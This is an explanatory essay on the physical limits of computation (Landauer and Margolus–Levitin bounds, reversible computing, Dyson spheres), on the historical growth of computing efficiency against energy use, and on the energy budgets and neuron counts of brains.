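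Gurses calculates that a sphere radiating 10^26 watts at 300 kelvins would have a radius of 1.3 × 10^11 metres, slightly less than the Earth's distance from the Sun. At 3 kelvins the radius would be 2.3 × 10^15 metres, and light would take three months to travel from the centre to the surface. Getting a hundred times as many erasures per joule therefore requires about 300 million times the radiating area. Unless the universe cools, no radiator can reach the current background temperature, because it would need an infinite area.

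If the radiator cannot grow, extra power makes it hotter, and each erasure then takes more energy. Gurses gives the example of a radiator with the Earth's surface area and distance from the Sun, which must also shed the sunlight it absorbs. It runs at 260 kelvins with 10^16 watts of computing and at 769 kelvins with 10^19, so a thousand times the power allows only about 340 times as many erasures. Once the computers' heat far exceeds the absorbed sunlight, the number of erasures grows as P^(3/4), where P is the power used for computing. Even with perfect hardware, then, a rise in the Kardashev index does not translate into operations at a fixed rate.

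A similar trade-off applies to a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical shell or swarm of collectors that captures most of a star's light. *Dyson Spheres* (2020), by the astronomer Jason Wright, noted that a large, cold sphere is better for computing because it extracts more useful work from starlight and needs less energy per operation. But Wright's *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) found that doubling the mass of a complete sphere raises its maximum computing rate by only about 20%, and that doubling the rate takes sixteen times the mass.

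Wright finds that builders with too little material to surround the star should put what they have as close to it as the parts can survive, because the extra light adds more computation than the lower efficiency takes away. Such a civilisation would run hot and perform fewer operations per joule than it could at a lower temperature, because it would be short of matter rather than energy.

### Computing without erasing

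In 1973 Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer can carry out any computation using only operations that lose no information, an approach called reversible computing. One suitable building block is the Toffoli gate, which has three inputs and three outputs. It leaves the first two bits unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate a second time restores the original bits, so no information is lost.

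A long computation built from such gates fills the memory with intermediate results, and erasing them would dissipate energy. The computer can avoid this by copying the answer into blank memory and then running the whole computation backwards, which returns the working memory to its starting state and leaves only the input and the answer. Lloyd compares the energy to a loan that the gate takes from a store such as a battery, uses to perform the operation and then returns.

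Bennett describes two kinds of machine that could work this way. In a ballistic computer, the parts coast through the computation at constant speed without releasing any heat. One such design, by Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli, uses colliding hard balls. A ballistic computer has to be isolated from outside heat and noise, but a Brownian computer tolerates thermal motion. Its parts jostle forwards and backwards, and a weak push gives them a net drift towards the answer. The heat released per step falls towards zero as the machine is run more slowly.

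Living cells do something similar when an enzyme copies DNA into RNA, a process Bennett considers reversible in practice as well as in principle. Gurses quotes Bennett's estimate that copying at the speed cells need uses about 20 kT per letter, or 14 times the Landauer limit per bit. Engineers have also built electronic circuits with reversible logic, and Lloyd reported that they produce considerably less heat than conventional ones.

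Adding machines can make up for running each one more slowly. Suppose the heat released per step is proportional to the machine's speed. Running a machine at half speed then halves the heat per step, and a second identical machine restores the original number of steps per second. The pair does the same work for half the power. A thousand machines at a thousandth of the speed would need a thousandth of the power. However, each chain of steps would take a thousand times as long, so the method cannot be used for problems whose steps must follow one another quickly.

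Reversible programs may also need more memory, to hold results that an ordinary program would overwrite. Programmers can save some of that memory by letting the program run longer. Bennett says that the reversible version of a computation need not use much more memory or time than the original.

Errors are harder to avoid. A stray vibration that flips a bit puts unwanted information into the machine, and removing it takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, as any erasure does. If one step in 10^10 goes wrong at room temperature, error correction alone uses an average of at least 2.9 × 10^-31 joules per step, one ten-billionth of the minimum for erasing a bit at every step. Wright argues that a Dyson sphere running reversible computers would likewise be limited by how quickly it could dispose of the entropy from its errors.

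Reversible computing makes power a weaker proxy for computation, because temperature alone no longer sets a minimum for ε, the energy per operation in the throughput equation. Two civilisations could use the same power at the same temperature, yet one could perform a billion times as many logical steps because its machines were slower, more numerous and less prone to error.

### Energy held and energy spent

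Quantum mechanics sets a different limit, which depends on how much energy a computer contains. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin asked how quickly a physical system can change from one state to another that a measurement could reliably tell apart from it. The answer of Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, is that the change takes at least

t = h / 4E = πħ / 2E

Here E is the system's average energy above the lowest it can have, h is Planck's constant, and ħ is h divided by 2π, or 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. If each such change counts as one operation, the maximum rate is 2E/(πħ) operations per second.

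The reason is that a quantum state is a combination of parts with different energies, each oscillating at a frequency proportional to its energy. The state becomes fully distinguishable from its starting point when these parts cancel in a sum called the overlap. The proof uses the inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x), which holds when x is zero or positive. Averaging it over all the parts, with x as the angle each has turned through, gives a bound on the overlap. When the overlap is zero, the cosine and sine terms both average to zero, leaving 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t cannot be less than h/4E.

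A system that alternates between two states can reach this rate, but one that passes through a long sequence of different states can go only half as fast, at 2E/h. On that basis, Margolus and Levitin calculate that adding one joule to a computer can never speed it up by more than about 3 × 10^33 operations per second.

In 2000 Lloyd applied the faster rate to an imaginary one-kilogram, one-litre laptop. By E = mc², a kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10^16 joules. If all that energy went into logic, the laptop could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. To use all the memory that physics allows, its matter would have to become radiation at about 590 million kelvins, a state Lloyd likens to a thermonuclear explosion. He estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter, storing one bit on each nucleus, could perform about 10^40 operations per second.

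These limits depend on the energy a computer contains, whereas power is the energy it uses each second. A kilogram of granite contains as much energy as Lloyd's laptop but computes nothing. Gurses notes that the Margolus–Levitin bound sets no minimum on the energy an operation consumes, because a reversible machine could reuse the same energy repeatedly. So neither the bound nor the laptop's 5.4 × 10^50 operations can be used to calculate the power a computer must consume.

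Lloyd's laptop would need enormous power in practice because of errors. Its surface can radiate away only so many erroneous bits each second, which limits it to fewer than one error in 10^10 operations. Lloyd calculates that even at that error rate, it would take in and give off 4.04 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the output of the Sun. Energy equal to the machine's entire mass-energy would pass through it in less than a nanosecond. He concludes that a real machine would have to run well below the maximum speed. The power requirement depends on the error rate and the temperature, so a laptop that made fewer errors would need less power.

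Energy may not limit the speed of computation at all. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a quantum system that can carry out a computation of any length while passing through only about three fully distinguishable states. The system's state is a wave spread over many steps at once, which moves along the sequence until the computation is complete. The whole computation takes about as long as the minimum time to flip a single bit, and the number of steps per unit of energy can grow without limit. This is consistent with the Margolus–Levitin theorem, which limits how fast a system can change between distinguishable states, because a logical step doesn't have to involve such a change. Jordan argues that deriving a limit on a computer's speed also requires assumptions about how densely it can pack information and how fast signals can travel.

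Actual quantum computers reach the Margolus–Levitin rate if E counts only the energy of the interactions that operate their gates, according to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025). They are far slower than Lloyd's laptop because nearly all their energy is in the mass of their parts. Adding mass to such a machine would raise its theoretical limit without making the machine faster.

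### A star's worth of computing

Suppose that a civilisation spends 10^26 watts, about a quarter of the Sun's output, entirely on computing. The number of operations it gets depends on the hardware:

| Hardware | One operation is | Joules per operation | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI hardware of 2026, by Sharma's estimate | one FLOP | 10^-12 | 10^38 |
| Bradbury's Matrioshka brain | one operation of the design | 10^-16 | 10^42 |
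| Landauer limit at 300 kelvins | one bit erased | 2.9 × 10^-21 | 3.5 × 10^46 |
| Landauer limit at 3 kelvins | one bit erased | 2.9 × 10^-23 | 3.5 × 10^48 |

Estimates of how many operations the same power can support differ by a factor of more than 10^10, partly because they use different units. A FLOP changes many bits inside a chip, so a machine that performs 10^38 FLOP per second performs far more than 10^38 bit operations per second. Gurses counts at least 16 bit operations for a FLOP on 16-bit numbers and at least 64 for one on 64-bit numbers. Sharma warns that the comparison between FLOP and the Landauer limit is only qualitative. FLOP have no fixed conversion to bit erasures, because the number of bits erased per FLOP depends on the circuit's design, and a reversible circuit might erase almost none.

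In Bradbury's Matrioshka brain, the innermost shell collects starlight, computes with it and radiates its waste heat outwards. The next shell is larger and cooler and runs on that heat, and the pattern repeats with each further shell. Reusing the heat in this way seems to allow more computation from the same star.

Wright tested this for shells that compute at the Landauer limit. The maximum rate for a single shell at temperature T, around a star with luminosity L and surface temperature T*, is

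r = (4/3) × L / (k ln 2) × (1/T − 1/T*)

The factor of 4/3 arises because radiation carries away a third more entropy per joule than heat flowing into surroundings at the same temperature. For a shell at 300 kelvins around a star at 6,000 kelvins, the formula gives 4.4 × 10^46 erasures per second from 10^26 watts, slightly above the simple figure in the table.

If a hotter shell at temperature T₁ sits inside one at T₂, the inner shell contributes 1/T₁ − 1/T* and the outer one 1/T₂ − 1/T₁. The T₁ terms cancel, so the total is 1/T₂ − 1/T*, the same as for the outer shell alone. The inner shell only moves some of the computing closer to the star. Wright finds that inner shells reduce the total if the engines that turn starlight into usable energy are less than perfect.

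Nesting might still help machines that work well above the Landauer limit. If the energy per operation depends on the hardware and not on temperature, the number of operations depends on how much work the shells can extract, and each shell can extract work from the heat of the one inside it. Wright calculates that five shells, at temperatures from 1,000 down to 10 kelvins, could do 3.56 times as much work as a single pass of the star's energy would supply. This doesn't violate conservation of energy, because the same joules do work several times as they pass to colder shells. Bradbury's assumed 10^-16 joules per operation is about 35,000 times the room-temperature limit, so his design may be a machine of this kind. Even an infinite number of shells over the same temperatures would give a factor of only about 5.4, far less than the gains available from better hardware.

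### From watts to a ceiling

For operations that erase random bits and shed the entropy as heat, the physics gives

operations per second ≤ P / (kT ln 2)

apart from the small correction for radiation. The ceiling needs both the power and the temperature, and it does not apply to reversible steps.

Musk's proposal to harness a millionth of the Sun's power for AI is well within this ceiling. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, 3.8 × 10^20 watts would support 3.8 × 10^32 FLOP per second, at least 35 billion times Sharma's estimate of the world's AI computing in 2024. Physics does not rule out that first link in his claim. But all the energy would end up as heat, and radiating it away at 300 kelvins would take a surface about 1,600 times the area of the Earth's. At 600 kelvins, the surface would need to be only about 100 times the Earth's, but the minimum energy needed for each erasure would double.

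We can't infer from the limit on computation per watt how close a civilisation comes to it. In Wright's model, the temperature of a complete Dyson sphere depends only on the star and the sphere's radius, so it is the same whether the energy inside runs computers or keeps a forest alive.

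## How much of humanity's growth in computing came from energy

World power use, P, rose about sixfold between 1950 and 2025. If people had devoted all of it to computing in both years, the number of operations per second, P/ε, would have risen about 30 trillion-fold, almost entirely because machines came to use less energy per operation, ε. These figures come from a September 2026 preprint by Gurses that uses the index Ξ to trace humanity's capacity for computing back to the abacus.

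### From the abacus to El Capitan

Gurses counts each bit of a result as one operation so that an abacus can be compared with a supercomputer. A ten-digit decimal number contains 10 × log2 10 bits, or about 33, so adding two such numbers counts as at least 33 operations. By the same rule, a FLOP on 64-bit numbers counts as at least 64.

Gurses measures both P and ε as primary energy. Delivering one joule of electricity took about 2.3 joules of primary energy in 2025, compared with 3.5 in 1950, when power stations were less efficient. For manual methods such as the abacus, Gurses counts the operator's metabolic energy, and for dates before 1950 humanity's power includes food and animal feed. The long-run history uses the technique that needed the least energy at each date, from a list of 216 ways of calculating, storing, sending and making things.

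ENIAC, the American machine of 1946 that was the first general-purpose electronic computer, drew 150 kilowatts and performed 5,000 ten-digit additions a second. That comes to 0.9 joules per operation, or 3.2 joules of primary energy. El Capitan draws 29.7 megawatts and performs 1.81 × 10^18 FLOP per second on 64-bit numbers, which comes to 5.9 × 10^-13 joules of primary energy per operation. The last column of the table gives the rate that all of humanity's power would have supported with each technique:

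| Year | Technique | Joules per operation | Humanity's power (watts) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 CE | Abacus | 12 | 8.8 × 10^10 | 7.2 × 10^9 |
| 1856 | Arithmometer, a mechanical calculator | 3.8 | 9.3 × 10^11 | 2.4 × 10^11 |
| 1913 | Comptometer, a calculator worked by keys | 2.2 | 2.3 × 10^12 | 1.0 × 10^12 |
| 1950 | ENIAC | 3.2 | 3.2 × 10^12 | 1.0 × 10^12 |
| 2025 | El Capitan | 5.9 × 10^-13 | 1.9 × 10^13 | 3.2 × 10^25 |

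Between ENIAC and El Capitan, the energy used per operation fell by 12.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and the world's power use rose by 0.8. Computing capacity therefore grew by 13.5 orders of magnitude, 6% of which came from the increase in power. On the index, Ξ rose by 1.35, of which power contributed 0.08. Better power stations and grids account for about 0.2 of the 12.7 orders, and better computers account for the rest.

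Before electronics, by contrast, most of the growth came from power. From 1 CE to 1946 the index rose by only 0.23, and power contributed 0.16 of that, about 70%. Over those nearly two thousand years, the energy per operation fell only from 12 joules to 2.2. ENIAC was much faster than the Comptometer but used more energy per operation.

Energy was therefore a better proxy for calculating capacity before 1946 than after it, although the early figures are rough. Gurses had no measured speed for an abacus user in 1 CE, so he used the speed of a champion in 1946. If users in 1 CE were five times slower than the champion, power's share of the gain falls from 70% to about half. Devoting all power to calculation is also least realistic for the distant past, because people could not use the energy from firewood to operate an abacus.

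Energy was already a poor proxy for how much information people could store and send. A Carolingian scribe in 793 used 29 joules to write down one bit, and an electric rotary press in 1929 used 0.0042 joules. Over that period, printing added 0.38 to the index for storage, while power added 0.14. Between 1795 and 1860, telegraphs added 0.23 to the index for communication, while power added 0.02.

### What the 6% depends on

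Computing capacity is energy use multiplied by efficiency, so there is no unique way to divide its growth between the two. Gurses gets a share of 6% for energy by using logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. Without logarithms, the same figures can make energy look far more important. If world power had stayed at its 1950 level, today's capacity would be 83% lower. But if efficiency had stayed at ENIAC's level, capacity would be only six times its 1950 level instead of 30 trillion times. The logarithmic share is more useful here because the Kardashev index is also logarithmic.

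Splitting the growth between energy and efficiency also doesn't show what caused it, because making efficient chips takes a lot of energy. Gurses estimates that a plant processing 100,000 silicon wafers a month draws 0.44 gigawatts of primary energy, about 0.5% of all the power humanity used in 1 CE. A civilisation with very little energy might never have developed efficient chips.

Changing the unit of computing makes little difference. Power still accounts for 5% to 6% of the gain since about 1950, whether computing is measured in additions or in switching events. Its share rises to 8% if the comparison starts with the arithmometer in 1856.

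The result depends more on whose power is counted. El Capitan uses far more power than ENIAC did, and if only each machine's own power is counted, the index rose by 1.48 between them, of which 0.21, or 14%, came from power. Among the leaders of the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, power contributed 0.24 and efficiency 0.54 between 1993 and El Capitan, so nearly a third of the gain came from building machines that draw more electricity. A computer's power is thus a better guide to its performance than a civilisation's total power is to its computing, though still a weak one across several decades.

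### Koomey's trend

Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011) published the best-known measurement of computing efficiency in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*. They divided the number of computations each machine performed in an hour at full load by the kilowatt-hours it used in that hour. Between 1946 and 2009, computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years. That makes 40 doublings in 63 years, or about 12 orders of magnitude, which is close to Gurses's figure. World power use, at its average growth rate since 1950, doubles about every 29 years.

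Speed and efficiency improved together because a smaller transistor switches faster and uses less power. It also costs less. Chip makers had to cut the power per transistor, because chips packed with more of them would otherwise have overheated. In the 1940s and 1950s, engineers had a similar reason to reduce the power of vacuum tubes, which heat made unreliable. Efficiency doubled even faster in that period, every 1.35 years.

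Efficiency gains have since slowed. Koomey's *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* reanalyses the 2011 data and finds that efficiency doubled every 2.6 years after 2000. The cause was the end of Dennard scaling. Under Dennard scaling, engineers could lower a transistor's voltage as they shrank it, which kept power per square millimetre constant. Samuel Naffziger and Jonathan Koomey point out in Electronic Design (2016) that doubling every year and a half improves efficiency a hundredfold in a decade, while doubling every two and a half years improves it only sixteenfold.

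Supercomputers have followed the slower trend. According to *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (high-performance computing), published in 2025, the best efficiency rose from 4.5 billion FLOP per joule in late 2013 to 65.39 billion in 2023, doubling about every 2.5 years. Even with a doubling time of 2.6 years, efficiency grows by 30% a year, while world power use has grown by an average of 2.4% a year since 1950.

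Full-load figures leave out much of what ordinary computers do. Naffziger and Koomey estimate that most machines run at their peak only 1% to 2% of the time, so designers can save energy by reducing the power drawn when idle. Between 2009 and 2016, the efficiency of servers doubled every 2.9 years at peak output but every 1.7 years in typical use. As idle power approaches zero, however, peak use accounts for most of the energy used, and further gains again depend on the chips' efficiency at full load.

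### The computers people actually built

Gurses's capacities are hypothetical, but Martin Hilbert and Priscila López counted the world's installed machines for *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011). They found that general-purpose computers could perform 6.4 × 10^18 instructions (basic commands to a processor) per second in 2007, and that this capacity had grown by 58% a year since 1986.

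A follow-up paper, *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (Hilbert and López, 2012), revised the rate to 61% and also counted processors built for particular tasks, such as graphics chips and the controllers in cars and microwave ovens. The combined total rose about 270,000-fold, from 7.3 × 10^14 instructions per second in 1986 to 1.96 × 10^20 in 2007. At its average growth rate, world power use would have grown by about 65% over those 21 years.

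Data from real machines support Gurses's conclusion. Koomey and colleagues found that the efficiency of personal computers doubled every 1.52 years from 1975 to 2009, which is also 58% a year, so efficiency alone could nearly account for the growth of general-purpose computing. The match is partly luck, because the two studies measure performance differently and the number of personal computers in use rose nearly fivefold between 1996 and 2008, so the power available to them must have risen too.

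Hilbert and López measured the hardware's computing capacity, which was much more than people used. Koomey and colleagues note that typical business servers approached full load only 5% to 15% of the time.

### The share of energy that goes to computing

The share of humanity's power that goes to computing, f, is small. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (1.75 exajoules) of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Generating and delivering that electricity took about 130 gigawatts of primary energy, or 0.7% of world supply. Sharma's figure of 0.24% is lower mainly because it compares electricity with primary energy without counting the losses in generation.

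The data-centre figure is an imperfect measure of f. It includes cooling and networks but leaves out computers in homes, offices, phones and vehicles. The IEA's *What the data centre and AI boom could mean*, from 2024, estimates that data centres use about half as much electricity as household devices such as computers, phones and televisions. Adding those devices would triple the share to about 2%, though much of the energy they use lights screens instead of performing operations.

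Computing uses such a small share of the world's energy that total energy use is a poor indicator of computing. Data-centre electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, but the extra primary energy was only about 0.1% of world supply. On its own, that would raise the Kardashev index by 0.00004. A mild winter or a slowdown in steelmaking could easily offset the increase.

Gurses's comparison sets f, the share of energy used for computing, to 1 at both dates, but the actual share has risen greatly. If the world's computers in 1950 together drew as much power as a hundred ENIACs, or 53 megawatts of primary energy, then data centres in 2025 drew about 2,400 times as much, or 3.4 orders of magnitude more. If El Capitan's efficiency is typical, actual computing grew by about 16 orders, and the increase in energy used for computing accounts for about a fifth of those orders. Most of that fifth came from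 the rise in f. Growth in the world's energy supply accounts for only 0.8 orders, or 5% of the total.

### Cheaper operations and rising electricity use

Computing has used more electricity overall even as each operation has come to take less energy. *Sustainable Computing* (2022) explains this by the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Better efficiency makes a service cheaper, so people buy more of it, and this extra demand, which economists call a rebound effect, can outweigh the saving.

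Koomey and colleagues found that personal computers' performance per machine and performance per kilowatt-hour both doubled about every year and a half. Makers used the gains in efficiency to sell faster machines, so a new computer at full load drew about as much power as the one it replaced. Total electricity use would have grown in proportion to the number of computers, which rose from 2 million in 1980 to 1.2 billion in 2008, but laptops, flat screens and better power management kept the increase smaller.

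Data centres have followed a similar course. According to the IEA, their electricity use grew by about 12% a year from 2017 to 2024, more than four times as fast as total electricity use. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports growth of 17% that year, against 3% for all electricity, even as the energy needed for each AI task fell rapidly. Enlit, an energy trade outlet, reports from the same IEA study that electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, while the energy per task had been falling by at least a factor of ten a year.

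If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, using a tenth of the energy per task and 50% more electricity overall would mean about fifteen times as many tasks. The mix did change, as the IEA points to energy-intensive uses as well as a growing number of users. But the calculation shows that electricity use can rise along with AI use and still badly understate its growth.

These figures don't prove that cheaper operations caused the rise in electricity use. AI systems also became more useful, and five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025. Demand might have grown quickly even if efficiency had not improved, though each task would then have cost far more. *Sustainable Computing* describes the effect of efficiency on total consumption as largely an economic question, because it depends on how strongly demand responds to price.

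### The room left for efficiency

A typical logic gate used 0.65 femtojoules (0.65 × 10^-15 joules) per switching event in 2023. That is about 230,000 times the Landauer limit at 300 kelvins, or 5.4 orders of magnitude above it. Including the energy lost in generating electricity widens the gap to 5.7 orders. Published figures for a single switching event range from 0.032 to 3 femtojoules, depending on how much of the wiring they include, so the gap before those losses could be from 4 to 6 orders.

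How long gates can keep improving depends on which trend continues. If their efficiency doubles every 2.6 years, they would reach the limit in about 46 years. But the industry roadmap that Gurses cites projects 0.33 femtojoules from 2033, half the 2023 figure. At that pace, reaching the limit would take about 180 years. Designers can still get more useful work from each switching event, so computers may improve faster than their gates do.

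Efficiency gains could also stop well before the Landauer limit. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the practical minimum for CMOS, the silicon technology used in almost all current chips, at around 100 femtojoules per operation, and argues that going lower will require new devices and materials. That minimum depends on the kind of operation, since Nvidia's B200 chip already uses about 25 femtojoules per 4-bit FLOP at its advertised peak.

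Superconducting circuits might reduce the energy per operation further. Gurses cites a design that releases 1.4 × 10^-21 joules per switching junction at 4.2 kelvins, less than the Landauer limit at room temperature. However, removing each joule of heat from the circuit takes at least 70 joules of work, and up to 10,000 in small refrigerators. With cooling included, circuits of this type use 1.5 to 4.5 orders of magnitude more energy than the room-temperature limit.

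Once ε stops falling, whether because of physics or engineering, irreversible computing can grow only through more total power or a larger share of it for computing, apart from a gain of at most about a hundredfold from rejecting heat at lower temperatures. Energy used for computing would then be a good proxy for operations, much as humanity's total power was a fair guide to its capacity for calculation before electronics. Growth would also be far slower, because world power takes nearly a century to rise tenfold at its average pace since 1950, while efficiency rises tenfold in less than nine years at its present rate of improvement.

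Total energy use would take longer to become a good proxy for computation. With f at 0.7%, computing could still grow about 140-fold by taking energy from other uses, without any growth in world energy supply. Total energy use would track operations only once f had also stabilised. Even then, reversible computing could let operations grow faster than energy use.

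## What brains show about energy, computation and intelligence

An adult human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a dim light bulb. It makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, and in infants the share is closer to 50%, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025). The extra energy in childhood supports the growth and rebuilding of connections in the brain (Jamadar, 2025). Brains let us test directly whether energy and computation are good measures of intelligence, because biologists can estimate how much of each a brain uses and psychologists can test what the person or animal can do.

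Power is a poor guide to what a brain is doing at a given moment. *The restless brain* reports that a mental task often raises the brain's power use by less than 5%, or under one watt. A mathematician's brain uses almost the same power when she works on a proof as when she daydreams.

### Estimating a brain's operations

Brains do not perform floating-point operations, so a figure in FLOP per second can only describe how much computing would be enough to do what a brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts on the question. His main method counts spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons send to one another across junctions called synapses:

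FLOP per second = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

The brain has about 100 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10^14 to 10^15 synapses in all. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but Carlsmith uses an average of 0.1 to 1, mainly because firing takes so much energy. He cites Peter Lennie's calculation that if neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fired an average of 1.8 times a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

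A spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. One addition, or 1 FLOP, may be enough to represent that. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP allows for other details, such as how the effect builds up and fades. Multiplying the low values gives 10^13 FLOP per second, and multiplying the high ones gives 10^17.

The lower synapse count fits the energy data better. According to Jan Karbowski's *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012), a synapse in the primate cortex uses 5,000 to 9,000 molecules of glucose a second, or about 3 × 10^-14 watts. At that rate, 10^14 synapses would need about 3 watts and 10^15 about 33, which is more than the whole brain uses.

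The formula leaves out the step in which a neuron combines its inputs and either fires or stays silent. The cost of that step depends on how detailed a model of the neuron needs to be. Carlsmith's figures for 100 billion neurons are:

| Model of one neuron | FLOP per time step | Time step | FLOP per second for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit of the kind used in artificial neural networks | 1 | 10 milliseconds | 10^13 |
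| Izhikevich's model of spiking | 13 | 1 millisecond | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which includes the currents through the cell's membrane | 120 | 0.1 milliseconds | 10^17 |
| Deep neural network trained to imitate a cortical neuron | 10^7 | 1 millisecond | 10^21 |

The last row comes from work on dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its inputs. Beniaguev and colleagues found in 2020 that they needed a seven-layer network to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one neuron. Carlsmith considers this suggestive but weak evidence, partly because a smaller network might also work. Dendrites also form a tree, which limits how many extra calculations they can add. In Carlsmith's example of a neuron with 1,000 inputs, giving each of ten branches its own calculation raises the total only from 1,010 to 1,120 FLOP.

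Researchers also disagree about how much the brain's slower chemical processes add to estimates of its computation. Learning changes the strength of synapses, and chemicals called neuromodulators adjust whole groups of neurons at once. Sharma writes that including dendrites and these slower processes raises the estimate by orders of magnitude. Carlsmith expects many of the slow processes to add little, because they take seconds or minutes, while spikes cross synapses at least 10^13 times a second across the brain. Several of the experts he consulted thought learning would roughly double the total.

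Carlsmith concludes that, given the right software, 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain at tasks. He puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 at under 10%. Popular figures can be higher than his main range. For example, IFLScience's *The human brain runs on 20 watts of power* quotes a researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology who says the brain performs 10^18 operations per second.

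### Brain-equivalents as a unit

A computer's size in brain-equivalents is its throughput divided by a brain's. Sharma uses 10^16 FLOP per second for one brain, which makes the world's AI computing in 2024 equal to between 180,000 and 1.1 million brains. With Carlsmith's range for the brain, the same hardware could equal between 18,000 and 1.1 billion brains.

Better neuroscience would narrow that range but would not make the unit a count of minds. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. An engineer can work out how many bricks it would take to build a bridge that does the same job, but no number of bricks is truly equivalent to the steel one, and a pile of bricks is not a bridge. Sharma calls the unit a yardstick, not a claim about minds. Yet when he describes a Type I civilisation that uses 1% of its power for computing, he writes of "roughly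 one digital mind per inhabitant", which treats the unit as a count of minds.

### Operations per joule in brains and chips

Sharma concludes that the brain is about 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude more efficient than current AI hardware, and that it remains more efficient despite a decade of progress in chips. This depends on his assumption that a brain performs at least 10^15 FLOP per second. Carlsmith's range of estimates is wider, and dividing it by the brain's 20 watts gives 5 × 10^11 to 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule. Sharma's realistic value for AI hardware is 10^12 FLOP per joule, so the brain could be half as efficient as the hardware or 5,000 times more efficient. At 10^15 FLOP per second, it would be 50 times more efficient.

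The comparison also favours the brain because it measures both the brain and the chip on the brain's own tasks. If a person did a chip's work instead, and took a minute over one long multiplication, their brain would use about 1,200 joules for a single FLOP, roughly 10^15 times as much as the chip.

Much of the energy in both goes to moving signals. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, separated the energy neurons use to combine their inputs from the energy they use to send signals. The preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. Levy and Calvert find that even the computation gets 10^8 times fewer bits per joule than the physical ideal.

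The 35-fold ratio depends on what counts as computing. *Synapses* describes an earlier energy budget, based on rats, in which 47% went to spikes and 34% to the currents they cause in receiving neurons. Counting those currents as computation would make the ratio much smaller.

Chips have a similar imbalance. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures of about 20 femtojoules for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, roughly 64,000 times as much. How many useful operations a watt supports therefore depends heavily on where a brain or a chip keeps its information, and neither power nor a count of operations captures this.

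### Comparing species

An African elephant's brain has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as the 86 billion in a human's. It also weighs more than three times as much, so it uses more power unless each gram uses less than a third as much as a gram of human brain. Large whales have even heavier brains. Elephants would rank above humans by total neurons, and probably by the power their brains use, which conflicts with what people know about the two species' abilities.

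The ranking improves if biologists count only neurons in the cortex, which handles functions such as reasoning and planning. About 98% of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that is best known for coordinating movement, and only 5.6 billion are in the cortex. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that neurons use about the same energy in different mammals, and in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* she used this to estimate what each species spends on its cortex. Converted into watts, her figures are:

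| Species | Neurons in the cortex | Estimated power of the cortex (watts) |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 13 million | 0.01 |
| Rat | 31 million | 0.02 |
| Capybara | 306 million | 0.23 |
| Owl monkey | 442 million | 0.33 |
| Macaque | 1.7 billion | 1.3 |
| Baboon | 2.9 billion | 2.2 |
| Orangutan | 5.5 billion | 4.1 |
| Human | 16 billion | 12 |

At the same rate, the elephant's cortex would use about 4 watts. The ranking looks plausible, and it corrects for size. For example, a capybara's brain is several times as heavy as an owl monkey's but has fewer cortical neurons. The power column adds no independent evidence, because Herculano-Houzel calculated it from the neuron counts. She also assumed the orangutan's figure, setting it at a third of the human number.

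Ranking species by their number of cortical neurons may also put at least one above humans. In 2014 Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human figure. The number is uncertain because they extrapolated from small samples of tissue.

Birds show that brains of similar size can have very different numbers of neurons. Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) dissolved bird brains into an even suspension of cell nuclei and counted the nuclei in samples of it. They found that parrots and songbirds, including crows, have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size. A blue-and-yellow macaw's brain weighs about 21 grams and has 1.9 billion neurons in the pallium, the part of a bird's brain that corresponds to the cortex. A macaque's brain weighs about four times as much and has 1.7 billion neurons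 in the cortex.

These counts help explain why crows have shown abilities comparable to those of some primates, as the *NSF Workshop Report* describes. Bird species that innovate more tend to have more neurons in the pallium, according to *Recent developments in parrot cognition*, but they also tend to have larger brains.

A brain's power use is a worse guide to intelligence than its neuron count when comparing birds with mammals. In 2022 von Eugen and colleagues measured glucose use in pigeons and found that an average neuron used about a third as much as a mammalian one. With the same power, a bird's brain could run about three times as many neurons as a mammal's.

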